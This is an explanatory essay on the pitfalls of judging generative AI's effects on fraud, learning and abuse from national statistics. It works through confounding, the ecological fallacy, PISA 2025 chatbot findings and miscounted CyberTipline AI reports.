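# Inferring the societal effects of generative AI from cross-national statistics

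## What does it mean to compare countries on the effects of generative AI?

Generative AI refers to AI systems that produce text, images, audio, video or code on request, such as the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Politicians, journalists and researchers argue about how these systems affect crime, schooling, work and public trust. Much of the argument relies on aggregate statistics, which are single figures for whole populations, such as a national crime rate or an average test score. Someone sees that a figure differs between two countries, or changed after a law, and credits or blames AI. Social scientists have spent decades working out when such inferences hold, in studies of older subjects such as drug laws and pornography.

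People can take an invented claim such as "fraud rose faster in countries that use more AI" as an answer to three different questions, even if the figures behind it are correct. The first is whether using AI makes a person more likely to lose money to fraud. The second is whether the presence of AI in a society raises the number of victims, including those who don't use it. The third is whether a law restricting AI would reduce that number.

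An invented country shows how much the answers can differ. It has a million adults, 300,000 of whom use a chatbot. Without generative AI, 10 in every 1,000 adults would lose money to a scam each year. With it, scammers, all of them abroad, write better messages and imitate voices, which raises the risk to 14 in 1,000 for people who do not use a chatbot. Chatbot users face the same scammers but sometimes ask the chatbot about a suspicious message, so their risk rises only to 11 in 1,000. The government then bans chatbots, but half of the users get around the ban, and the scammers carry on as before.

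| Situation | Chatbot users | Victims among users | Victims among non-users | All victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generative AI | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Generative AI, no ban | 300,000 | 3,300 | 9,800 | 13,100 |
| Generative AI with a ban | 150,000 | 1,650 | 11,900 | 13,550 |

Using a chatbot lowers a person's risk by 3 in 1,000, but the technology as a whole adds 3,100 victims. The ban adds another 450, because the public loses a defence while scammers keep their tools. I chose the numbers so that the signs differ, but nothing in the story is far-fetched. A campaigner who promised that the ban would prevent 3,100 people from becoming victims would be wrong about both the direction and the size of its effect.

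### Counterfactuals, confounders and some notation

The effect of a law, ban or release is the difference between what happened in a place and what would have happened there without that change. The outcome without the change is called the counterfactual. Researchers estimate it for treated countries, where the change took effect, by using control countries without the change.

Write Y_jt(1) for the outcome, say reported frauds per 100,000 people, in country j in year t with the treatment, and Y_jt(0) for the outcome in the same country and year without it. The effect is

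Y_jt(1) − Y_jt(0).

A country either has the treatment in a given year or does not, so nobody ever observes more than one of the two terms. Better record-keeping would not supply the other. Researchers have to estimate it, and the usual raw material is some other country, k, that went without the treatment. The difference between the two countries' figures then splits into two parts:

Y_jt(1) − Y_kt(0) = [Y_jt(1) − Y_jt(0)] + [Y_jt(0) − Y_kt(0)].

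The first bracket is the effect of AI, and the second is the gap that would have existed between the countries without it. Suppose the treated country records 130 frauds per 100,000 and the control country records 100. If the treated country would have had 120 without AI, then AI added 10 and the other 20 come from the gap. If it would have had 140, then AI prevented 10. The published figures, and so the difference of 30, are the same in both cases.

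The second bracket often contains a confounder, which is something that affects both exposure and outcome and so can create a false link between them. Exposure here means how much a population has access to, uses or encounters generative AI. Income is an obvious candidate, because richer populations use more AI and also keep more of their money in online accounts, where a fraudster in another country can reach it. The invented claim is about how fast fraud rose, and comparing changes removes any constant gap between countries, but not a gap that was already widening, for instance because one country was moving its banking online faster.

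Confounders can account for much of a difference between countries. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people use AI less where the main language has little online text for models to learn from. The "treatment" is having such a language, and the outcome is AI use. In the raw figures for 2025, 9.9% of working-age people in those countries used AI, against 21.3% elsewhere, a gap of more than 11 percentage points. After adjustment for income per head, electricity, internet access and age structure, the gap was about 2 points. The estimated counterfactual, meaning AI use in these countries without the language handicap, was 12.1%, against an observed 10.0%.

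The 12.1% is a statistical model's estimate, not an observed value. After weighting, the comparison countries behind it carried about as much information as 21 equally weighted ones. Under two of the four estimation methods the team tried, the range of plausible effects just reaches zero. The team did not adjust for literacy, although it names literacy as a limit on use. Some language effect is believable because the mechanism is so direct, but the drop from 11 points to 2 is the more reliable finding.

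The notation also implicitly assumes that "1" means the same thing in every country. That may be nearly true of a law, but it isn't true of "using more AI". Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, studied conversations with a free chatbot and found that schooling was the most common use in most countries, especially in poor ones, while leisure use rose with national income. Two countries with the same share of users may therefore have had rather different treatments, one mostly homework and the other mostly entertainment. The notation further assumes that a country's outcome depends only on its own treatment, but scammers who work across borders affect outcomes in other countries.

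### What people say generative AI does

Disputed claims about generative AI cover many outcomes. The table lists the most common ones, how AI would cause each one, and the kind of national statistic people cite.

| Claimed effect | How it would come about | National figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual image abuse | Someone turns ordinary photographs of a real person into sexual images | Police records, reports to hotlines |
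| Fraud by impersonation | Scammers copy a relative's voice or a manager's face | Reported cases and losses |
| Political deception | Fabricated videos or news sites mislead voters | Surveys of trust, election results |
| Harm from companion chatbots | Users come to depend on a chatbot that plays a friend or partner | Rates of self-harm and suicide |
| Loss of human-made content | Readers take an AI answer and stop visiting the sites behind it | Site traffic, jobs for writers and artists |
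| Higher productivity | Workers finish tasks sooner | Output per hour worked |
| Better learning | Pupils get a patient tutor | Average test scores |
| Access to knowledge | People far from a doctor, lawyer or library get answers | No standard figure |

People can be victims of image abuse, impersonation and political deception without ever having used an AI tool. Comparing users with non-users would miss most of this harm, because both groups receive the same scam calls. Companion chatbots, tutoring and office work mainly affect the user, so comparing individuals can capture much of the effect.

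Some of the claims have already led to calls for legislation. In November 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron told Les Echos that uses of AI must be banned if they put children at risk, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Macron wants AI ban wherever it threatens children*. If France passed such a ban and children's mental health then improved, supporters would cite the improvement as evidence, but they would also need an estimate of what would have happened without the ban.

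The finding about schooling shows that pupils and students in poor countries use chatbots for their studies, but not whether they benefit. They may be learning more or have stopped doing their own homework, and only a measure of what they know afterwards would show which.

### Why some countries have more AI than others

If countries got AI at random, the gap in the second bracket would average out to zero over many countries. But companies, governments and economic conditions determine which countries get it, and each affects comparisons differently.

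AI companies withhold services from some countries. Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, does not offer it in Russia or China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives legal, regulatory and security reasons, and extends the ban to firms anywhere that are more than half owned by companies from those regions. In November 2026, Russian media reported a "new" ban on employees of Russian companies abroad, starting on the 12th. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a 'new' Claude AI ban* (2026) compared Anthropic's lists of supported countries from May and November and found them identical; the rule dated from the year before. A researcher who relied on the news reports would have looked for the effect of a change that had not happened. However, a few weeks earlier Meduza had reported complaints from users who said they lost their accounts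 after an identity check showed they had a Russian passport, so access may have shrunk even though the rule had not changed.

People can still use generative AI in a country where a company withholds its product. ChatGPT is unavailable in China, but RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that some people there reach it or Claude through VPNs, services that hide a user's location. It also reported that the absence of American products has spurred Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu to build their own models. A study that treated China as a country without generative AI would therefore not measure the effect of having the technology.

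Companies sometimes withhold a product from some countries and blame a law. *Apple ships Siri AI today but not in the EU or China* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Apple left out the European Union and China when it launched Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its assistant, on 14 September 2026. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) attributes the European gap to the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that obliges the largest platforms to open up to competitors. Apple says regulators rejected every proposal it made for letting rival assistants in safely. The EU blames Apple, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). The restriction covers iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches, but Europeans can use Siri AI on a Mac.

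It is harder to explain why Google does not offer Gemini Spark, a tool that carries out tasks on the web, in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Constantin (2026), in *Google adds three features to its AI plans*, noted that the company gave no reason. The Digital Markets Act can explain the decision at most partly, because it does not apply in Switzerland or the UK.

Cases like this are useful to researchers because the difference in access is less likely than a difference in income to be confounded. Apple's dispute with Brussels over rival assistants has little to do with how much fraud Europeans suffer. But Siri AI is one of many such products, and Europeans without it can open ChatGPT on the same phone, so the difference in total exposure to generative AI may be slight.

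Governments also limit access directly. Some block a service at home, as Italy did with ChatGPT in 2023, and others can cut off people abroad. According to Masnick (2026) on the blog Techdirt, Anthropic shut down access to its newly released models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 after the US government put export controls on them. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* describes the same episode as a block on foreign users. A study of the episode could use the United States as a control country if only foreigners lost the models, but it would have no control country if everyone lost them.

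Comparing countries that restrict AI with countries that don't can also mislead, because governments tend to act where they see harm. If the countries with the worst fraud are the first to restrict AI, they may still have more fraud than other countries even if every restriction reduces it.

Income, connectivity and language account for much of the rest. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity and an internet connection, and that the gap between richer and poorer countries widens sharply below a national income of $20,000 per head. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. Individual countries can differ much more. RYT9 (2026), a Thai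 news site, reports Microsoft's second-quarter estimates as 73.3% for the United Arab Emirates and 13.4% for Thailand. Microsoft bases these estimates on activity on its own products.

The Emirates and Thailand also differ in wealth, in who lives there and in how people pay for things, and each of these could affect fraud. Language may be a cleaner source of variation, since nobody chose a national language with chatbots in mind, but a model's language ability can also affect a country through people outside it. A model that improves in Japanese helps both Japanese office workers and foreign scammers who could not previously write a convincing letter in Japanese. Fraud can therefore rise without any increase in Japanese users, and a study that counted only users would miss this effect.

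### Why people turn to national figures anyway

Given these obstacles, the natural alternative is to give an AI tool to some individuals at random, withhold it from others and compare the two groups. This is usually the better method for measuring effects on users. Rijo mentions a randomized experiment with 1,065 Chrome users, which found that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, reduced clicks through to websites. Because assignment to the summaries was random, the second bracket is close to zero and the result is about as reliable as social science gets.

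It does not answer the question that worries publishers, though, which is whether websites close and writers give up when a whole population stops clicking. A thousand people in an experiment are too few to have that effect. Some effects exist only at the level of a population, such as the result of an election, the general level of trust in video evidence or the going rate for illustration. In October 2026 Meduza reported on deepfakes, fabricated videos in which celebrities urged Americans not to vote for Democrats in the midterm elections, and said that US intelligence held Russia responsible. An experiment could measure how one such video affects a viewer, but not how thousands of them affect a campaign in which opponents, journalists and platforms all respond.

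A law also usually applies to the whole territory of the government that passes it. The clean way to learn what a national ban does would be to impose it on a randomly chosen half of the world's countries, but no authority has the power to do that. Even if one did, there are only about 200 countries, and scammers in countries without the ban could still call people in countries with it.

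## Does a pattern across countries hold for the people in them?

Suppose that fraud is more common in countries where more people use chatbots. Chatbot users may or may not lose money to scammers more often than their neighbours do. National figures alone rarely show which is true, and the pattern among individuals sometimes runs the other way. Concluding that a pattern between groups also holds between the individuals in them is called the ecological fallacy ("ecological" here refers to data about areas).

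### Literacy in the 1930 census

In 1950 the sociologist W. S. Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, measured how much a pattern across places can differ from the pattern among the people in them. He used 1930 US census data on 97 million people aged ten and over to calculate the correlation between illiteracy and being born abroad, and between illiteracy and being Black. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two things have no straight-line relation. He calculated each correlation for individuals, then for the percentages in the 48 states, and then for the percentages in the Census Bureau's nine divisions, which are groups of states.

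| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | 48 states | 9 divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |

Among immigrants, 9.9% were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the United States. Yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. Robinson reported this reversal without explaining it. The usual explanation is that immigrants settled mainly in the industrial North, where most people born locally had learned to read, and few went to the South, where states had given Black children little schooling.

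Robinson's counts fit this. He printed separate tables for four of the nine divisions, all in the North or on the Pacific coast. In those four, 2.7% of people were illiterate. Subtracting their counts from his national totals gives a rate of 5.8% for the other five, which include the whole South. Immigrants who could not read raised New York's illiteracy rate, but it was still lower than Mississippi's.

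The correlation between race and illiteracy keeps its sign but grows from 0.203 across individuals to 0.946 across divisions. Five in six Black Americans could read, so race was a poor guide to whether a particular person could. Averaging over a division removes the variation among its residents and leaves only the differences between divisions. Robinson showed that merging small areas into larger ones generally raises the correlation, so a correlation of 0.9 between countries can occur even when the relation between people is very weak.

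### How the patterns combine

A slope is the difference in outcome that goes with a one-unit difference in exposure. The between-country slope comes from national averages, weighted by population. The within-country slope comes from comparing people only with others in their own country. The total slope comes from pooling everyone and ignoring borders. An exact equation connects them:

total slope = h × between-country slope + (1 − h) × within-country slope,

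where h is the share of the variation in exposure that lies between countries. To see why, write each person's exposure as the national average plus that person's distance from it, and do the same for the outcome. Within any country the distances add up to zero, so the cross-terms vanish. The total covariance is then C_b + C_w, a part from between countries and a part from within them, and the variance of exposure splits in the same way into V_b + V_w. The total slope is (C_b + C_w) / (V_b + V_w). Since the between-country slope is C_b / V_b, the within-country slope is C_w / V_w and h is V_b / (V_b + V_w), the equation follows. Robinson's paper has the same relation in terms of correlations.

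In each of three hypothetical countries with the same number of adults, fraud has 5 fewer victims per 1,000 chatbot users than per 1,000 non-users.

| Country | Share using a chatbot | Victims per 1,000 users | Victims per 1,000 non-users | Victims per 1,000 adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| B | 50% | 11.5 | 16.5 | 14 |
| C | 80% | 19 | 24 | 20 |
| All three | 50% | 14.5 | 13.5 | 14 |

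Between A and C, use rises by 60 percentage points and fraud by 12 per 1,000, so the between-country slope is 12 / 0.6 = 20 per 1,000. The within-country slope is −5. The variance of use is 0.06 between countries and 0.25 overall, so h is 0.06 / 0.25 = 0.24. The total slope is therefore 0.24 × 20 + 0.76 × (−5) = 1. This matches the bottom row, where users have 1 more victim per 1,000 than non-users across all three countries, although they have 5 fewer within each country.

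The between-country slope of 20 is the sum of 25 and −5. The 25 is the slope for non-users, whose risk rises from 9 to 24 per 1,000 between A and C, and the −5 comes from users' lower risk. The 25 could be due to a confounder, such as more online banking in C, or it could be a real effect of generative AI on the whole population, if scammers with better tools reach everyone in C. We could not tell which explanation is right even with complete data on every individual in the three countries. The −5 may not be an effect of chatbots either, because cautious people may both check suspicious messages with a chatbot and avoid scams anyway.

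### What totals alone allow

Often the only data are national totals. The sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis showed in 1953 that these totals still limit what the rates within each group can be. Suppose 30% of people use an AI tool and 5% are victims of fraud, but nobody knows how many people are in both groups. If every victim is a user, then 5 out of every 30 users are victims, or 16.7%. If no victim is a user, the rate among users is 0%, so the true rate must be between 0% and 16.7%. The range for non-users is 0% to 7.1%, and one group's rate is highest when the other's is lowest. The same totals therefore fit a country where every victim is a user and one where none is.

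If u is the share of the population that uses the tool and v is the share that are victims, the share of users who are victims is at least (v − (1 − u)) / u, or zero if that is negative, and at most v / u, or 100% if that is larger. For a rare harm, the lower limit is zero unless nearly everyone uses the tool. For a common outcome, it can be well above zero. If 30% use the tool and 90% distrust online video, at least two thirds of users must distrust it, because even if all non-users do, they make up only 70% of the population, and the other 20% must be users.

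Figures for smaller areas can narrow the range considerably. Suppose the country with 30% users and 5% victims consists of two halves with equal populations. In the north, 2% use the tool and 9% are victims, while in the south, 58% use it and 1% are victims. For every 100 people in each half, there are 60 users and 10 victims in total. At most 2 northern victims can be users, because the north has only 2 users, and at most 1 southern victim can be, because the south has only 1 victim. So at most 3 of the 60 users (5%) and at least 7 of the 140 non-users (5%) are victims, which means users cannot have a higher rate than non-users. This is a firm conclusion about individuals from totals alone, but it does not establish causes.

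Getting a single number instead of a range requires an assumption. A common method, which the statistician Leo Goodman proposed in 1953, assumes that neither users' risk nor non-users' risk varies between areas, and draws a straight line through the areas' totals. For countries A, B and C, the line rises from 4 victims per 1,000 where nobody uses a chatbot to 24 where everybody does. This implies that users are six times as likely as non-users to be victims, although in each country they are less likely. The method fails here because a person's risk depends on the country as well as on chatbot use. *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* relaxes the assumption by letting each group's rate change in a straight line with the group's share of the population. It gives ranges again, often narrower than Duncan and Davis's, and draws on 8,430 datasets for which the true individual figures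 were known.

### Computers and chatbots in PISA 2025

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, runs PISA, a test of 15-year-olds that provides data on both individuals and countries. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took the 2025 round, the first since chatbots became publicly available. The OECD published the results in September 2026. It treats 20 points on the test as roughly a year of learning, and calls the participants "education systems" because places such as Macao take part separately.

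Data on computers show how far a pattern across countries can differ from the pattern within them. The figures in the table come from the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*. The correlations in brackets are adjusted for national income per head.

| School resource | Score difference within systems | After adjusting for family background | Correlation across OECD countries | Correlation across all systems |
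|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers per student | 0 points | 0 points | 0.44 (0.46) | 0.60 (0.37) |
| Principal reports a lack of digital resources | −13 points | −2 points | −0.44 (−0.37) | −0.66 (−0.37) |

Within the average OECD country, students at schools with more computers score no higher, so the 0.60 correlation across countries is not by itself a good reason to buy more computers. Part of the correlation comes from wealth, since rich countries can afford both computers and good schools. The OECD's *Executive Summary* attributes about half of the variation in countries' performance to national wealth. But wealth can't explain all of it, because adjusting for wealth hardly changes the correlation among OECD countries. Another possible explanation is that well-run school systems do many things well, including buying equipment.

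The estimate of zero within countries may also be biased. In 28 systems, disadvantaged schools have more computers per student than advantaged ones, possibly because governments send equipment where students are struggling. If so, that allocation could hide a benefit of the computers. Adjusting for family background removes only the bias that comes from differences in family background.

Chatbot use goes with lower scores both within and across education systems. *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026) reports that students who do not use chatbots to summarise texts, do preliminary research or draft assignments score about 20 points higher in science, on average, than those who do. Systems where students use chatbots more often for schoolwork also tend to have lower average scores. The R² is 0.16, so differences in use statistically account for 16% of the variation in average scores, equivalent to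 a correlation of −0.4.

The gap among individual students remains after adjusting for family background. According to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns*, students who never or almost never draft texts with AI score 509 after the adjustment, against 481 for those who do so almost daily. Poverty is unlikely to explain this 28-point gap. Students who avoid AI for schoolwork tend to come from poorer families and frequent users from richer ones, so the adjustment should widen the gap, if anything. By contrast, the adjustment removed nearly all of the difference associated with a shortage of digital resources.

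Other results fit less easily with the idea that chatbots simply damage learning. Students who use AI "to help me learn" about once a week score about the same as non-users, after adjustment for family background, while daily and occasional users both score lower. If each use did a little harm, occasional users would score higher than weekly ones. The gap also varies by country. Students who draft texts with AI every week or every day score 29 points lower than their classmates in Canada and 36 lower in New Zealand, two countries whose samples fell short of PISA's standards. In Thailand they score 24 points higher, and in Macao 21 higher.

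The OECD cautions that the relationships need not mean that AI lowers scores, and may reflect "a complex mix of who adopts AI and how they use it". Students who find science hard may hand more of their work to a chatbot. Similarly, the OECD suggests that low-performing school systems may have adopted AI faster to compensate. The agreement between the student and country patterns is therefore weaker evidence that AI lowers scores than it looks, because reverse causation could produce both.

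The case for the causal reading is serious. Schleicher, who heads the OECD's education directorate, argues that learning requires a struggle with new material, and that a chatbot can remove that struggle. The Star also mentions a study of 27,000 Chinese students in which AI use cut homework time and raised homework marks but led to significantly worse exam results. It is quite plausible that AI use harms some students, but the PISA gap does not measure how much.

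National averages offer a rough check on that size. If the 20 points were entirely an effect of AI, and half of all students used chatbots in this way, the average science score would have dropped by 10 points. In OECD countries it fell by 3 points between 2022 and 2025. Recovery from the pandemic may have offset part of a larger fall, but it would have had to offset 7 of the 10 points.

The choice between levels and changes matters as well. Chatbots were not publicly available until late 2022, so a system's use in 2025 is more or less its increase since the previous test. Schleicher lists ten systems where more than 40% of students draft texts with AI at least weekly. Nine of them have comparable science scores for 2022, and their average change was a gain of about 13 points:

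| Heavy-use system | Science score, 2025 | Change since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 560 | −2 |
| Macao | 541 | −2 |
| Türkiye | 494 | +18 |
| United Arab Emirates | 458 | +26 |
| Ukrainian regions | 448 | −1 |
| Thailand | 432 | +23 |
| Mongolia | 424 | +12 |
| Saudi Arabia | 413 | +23 |
| Philippines | 373 | +17 |

People could use correct figures from the same test to argue that AI helps, by quoting these gains, or that it harms, by quoting the correlation of −0.4. The gains are no better as proof than the correlation, because several of these countries started from low scores and may have been catching up for other reasons. Both arguments also assume that "once or twice a week" means the same thing to students everywhere.

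Some press coverage skipped these difficulties. In the Fortune article *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, Hong (2026) wrote that PISA had found AI "has led to" a decline in skills and test scores, although the article later quotes the OECD's caution. It also mentions that scores have been falling since 2003, long before students could use chatbots for homework.

In PISA 2025, education systems where more schools banned phones had lower science scores, with a correlation of −0.26 after adjusting for income. But the spread of bans between 2022 and 2025 was almost uncorrelated with changes in scores (0.03). The OECD suggests that systems with weak results were more likely to introduce bans, which would be a case of reverse causation.

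### The opposite mistake

It is also a mistake to conclude that something has no effect on a population just because it makes no difference between individuals. Epidemiologists call this the atomistic fallacy. Where nearly everyone has had a measles vaccine, the disease stops spreading, and even unvaccinated people rarely catch it. Comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people there would show only a small difference in cases, even though the vaccine is the reason there are so few.

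Generative AI could change scores across a whole country without creating a gap between students who use it and those who don't. Suppose half the students in a country write their essays with chatbots, and teachers stop setting essays because they can't tell who wrote what. Every student gets less practice and scores 10 points lower. Users and non-users score the same, so the within-country slope is zero even though the country's average has fallen by 10 points. If the teachers had replaced essays with something better, the average could have risen, again with no gap.

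The lack of a link between computers and scores within countries does not prove that a country gains nothing from equipping its schools. A system with computers everywhere can train all its teachers to use them and adapt its curriculum, which also benefits students in schools with fewer machines. Comparing schools in the same country would miss this benefit, while comparing countries could detect it but would mix it with the effects of other differences between them.

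### Neighbouring countries are not separate evidence

Statistical tests usually treat each country as an independent observation. Francis Galton objected to this kind of assumption in 1888, when the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies. Galton pointed out that some societies might share a custom because they had copied it or inherited it from a common ancestor, which would make them duplicates of one observation. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem.

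PISA has the same problem. Six of the seven highest science scores belong to systems in East or South-East Asia, and three of the systems (Macao, Hong Kong and a group of four Chinese cities and provinces) are parts of China. Many of these places share a tradition of demanding exams and private tutoring. If they also used AI unusually little or unusually much, AI use would correlate with scores even if AI had no effect. Four of the ten heavy-use systems, Thailand, the Philippines, Singapore and Viet Nam, are also close neighbours.

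If n countries fall into regions of m countries each, and countries in the same region resemble one another with a correlation of r_x in exposure and r_y in outcome, they carry roughly as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1) × r_x × r_y) independent countries. For example, if 90 countries fall into 15 regions of six and both correlations are 0.7, the result is 90 / 3.45, or about 26. With 90 independent countries, a correlation is statistically significant at the usual 5% level once it exceeds about 0.21 in either direction. With 26, it has to exceed 0.39. The correlation of −0.4 between AI use and science scores would be well past the first threshold but only just past the second. The 0.7 is invented, and the true resemblance could be stronger or weaker, but few published comparisons check.

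A few unusual countries can also create a correlation. The OECD found that in systems where phone bans spread, more students limited their leisure time on devices at school to an hour a day, with a correlation of about 0.3. When it removed the Dominican Republic, Hungary and New Zealand, the correlation fell to 0.14 and was no longer statistically significant. Repeating the calculation without each region in turn is an easy way to test for this. Comparing countries only with others in their own region is stricter, but it discards much of the data.

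### When a correlation across countries is informative

Comparisons between countries have sometimes pointed to a real cause. In 1955 the British epidemiologist Richard Doll compared 11 countries and found that those with higher cigarette consumption in 1930 had more lung cancer deaths among men in 1950, with a correlation of about 0.7. This was convincing because studies of individual patients had already linked smoking to lung cancer, and the twenty-year gap matched the time the disease takes to develop. The comparison between countries also helped rule out the possibility that smokers in one country happened to be unusual in some other way.

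For chatbots and learning, the equivalent would be randomized experiments in which students do worse after using a chatbot, together with larger falls in scores where use grew most. The PISA figures on changes currently show the opposite, at least for the heaviest users.

When the question is about countries, such as whether fabricated videos lower a nation's trust in news, the ecological fallacy does not arise and the between-country slope is the right quantity to use. Confounding can still bias that slope, and comparing individuals would not remove the bias.

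Single countries can also disprove sweeping claims. Japan and Estonia score near the top in science with relatively little use of AI for schoolwork, so a country does not need chatbots to do well. Singapore scores even higher with heavy use, so heavy use does not prevent high scores. Neither case shows how chatbots affect an average student, because Singapore might have scored higher or lower without them.

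National figures are also more useful where exposure is nearly universal or nearly absent, because Duncan and Davis's range is then narrow for one of the groups. If 95% of students use chatbots and 20% fail a test, between 15.8% and 21.1% of users fail it. For the remaining 5% the range is 0% to 100%, so the totals are still not enough to tell whether users do better or worse than non-users. Few countries are near either extreme. In The Star's figures, almost 40% of students in Japan avoid AI for schoolwork, against 4% in Viet Nam. Even in a sample with equal numbers of students from just these two countries, only about a fifth of the variation in use would be between the countries (h ≈ 0.19). The rest would be among students in the same country, which national averages do not measure.

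## Do different countries' figures measure the same thing?

The 1930 census put the same questions to everyone, and PISA gives every student the same kind of test. Figures on fraud or sexual abuse seldom have such an origin. Police forces, hotlines and companies compile them in the course of other work, each under its own rules, so the published number depends on how they count as well as on how much harm there is:

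recorded events = real events × reporting rate.

The reporting rate is the share of real events that end up in the official count, and it is itself a product of four shares:

reporting rate = noticing × reporting × legal definition × recording.

An event enters official statistics only if someone notices it and tells the authorities, the law covers it, and an official records it. Suppose that in one country people use AI to make sexual images of 1,000 acquaintances in a year. Of the victims, 800 find out and 400 of them go to the police. The law covers 320 of these cases and the police record 200, so the reporting rate is 20%. The next year, a campaign persuades 600 of the 800 victims who find out to go to the police. The law covers 480 of these cases and the police record 300. The reporting rate rises to 30% and the official count rises by 50%, although the harm has not changed.

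The same ten-point rise in the reporting rate would matter much less for a crime that people usually report, because going from 80% to 90% would increase the count by only 12.5%. Official counts are therefore most sensitive to changes in reporting for harms that victims tend not to report, such as sexual abuse and online fraud.

The equation also leaves out false entries, records that don't correspond to an event of the right kind. These must be added to the product, and in the best-known statistic on generative AI and sexual abuse they outnumber all other records.

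### The CyberTipline's AI reports

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline, which collects reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. US law requires technology companies to report such material when they become aware of it, and they send almost all the reports. NCMEC began tracking reports linked to generative AI in 2023. Its *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 for that year, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025, a more than 300-fold increase.

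News outlets reported the growth before the full-year figure was out. The Star's *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025), reprinted from a July New York Times article, gave 485,000 reports of AI-generated abuse material for the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. NCMEC's own mid-year comparison, published in September and relayed in HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI*, gave 440,419 reports, up from 6,835 a year earlier.

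According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*, which reprints a January 2026 Bloomberg investigation, Amazon scanned data it was gathering to train its models, compared the files with a database of known abuse images and reported the matches. Amazon said that none of them was AI-generated. It had deliberately set the matching threshold low, which by its own account produced "a high percentage of false positives". The reports therefore concerned existing images of real children or, in many cases, probably no abuse at all.

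Nobody outside had noticed this because the reporting form has a single checkbox marked "Generative AI". The technical documentation reserves it for content the company believes is AI-made. In practice, as the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn explained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, companies also ticked it for old abuse images in training data, typed requests and attempts to upload an abuse image to an AI tool. Pfefferkorn had learned this from interviews with companies and NCMEC staff in early 2025, but could still only guess at what Amazon's number meant. At least 78% of the reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated material. The misreading lasted half a year and appeared in the press release for a Senate bill.

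The letter asked NCMEC for a form that separates these cases. NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of rebuilding its reporting system, but that any form contains only what companies choose to enter, and that Amazon had supplied neither the files nor their digital fingerprints. One extra box for training data would have been enough to prevent the headlines, though a more detailed form would not have forced Amazon to give more information.

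NCMEC has since published a breakdown of the 2025 total:

| What the company reported | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data, with nothing police could act on | 1,100,000 |
| Abuse material in other companies' training data | 12,000 |
| A user put an abuse file into an AI tool without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| A user uploaded a file and typed prompts to generate abuse material | 30,000 |
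| A user generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chats | 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | 133,000 |

All the figures are rounded. The rows below Amazon's add up to 330,000, but the total minus Amazon's figure is about 400,000. NCMEC later revised the page, which now gives "more than 400,000" for the year without Amazon and lists over 200,000 in the last row.

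Pfefferkorn concluded in January that reports of AI-generated material were "very low-volume", and the CyberTipline's director had told Bloomberg much the same about AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon. The breakdown suggests that both were too reassuring. Even without Amazon, the 2025 count is six times 2024's total of 67,000. If that total includes the 30,759 reports that Amazon's AI division filed in 2024, the other companies' reports grew about elevenfold. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* uses a different figure, 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made material. In four fifths of these, someone put an abuse file into an AI tool without typing anything, and the breakdown does not show how often the tool produced a new image. The number for 2025 is somewhere between 7,000 and 400,000, depending on what is counted.

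Companies also leave the box unticked for files that are AI-generated. Between 2023 and 2025 NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 of the images and videos they received as AI-generated, while companies had marked only about 11,000. Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025) similarly reports that platforms are confident they can detect AI-made material but don't label it consistently. Just matching NCMEC's staff would raise the number of files they label about fourteenfold. Some of that rise will probably happen, since Google has announced a system that tags AI-generated abuse material automatically.

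Better evidence of growth comes from a smaller count by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline whose analysts look at the files themselves. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that 4,586 of the 449,298 abuse images recorded in 2025 were AI-generated, about 1%, and IWF (2026) found more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The total still depends on how many analysts there are and where they look, but companies can't multiply it by ticking a box.

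### Why a US count gives no national rates

In 2025, 77% of CyberTipline reports concerned users outside the United States, and NCMEC has a count for nearly every country. NCMEC's *Thoughtful Data Analysis* divides the 2023 counts by population and gets 14.55 reports per 1,000 people for Bangladesh, 6.30 for India, 6.22 for Singapore and 6.19 for Sri Lanka. It presents these rates as a guide to police workload and warns against reading them as the amount of abuse.

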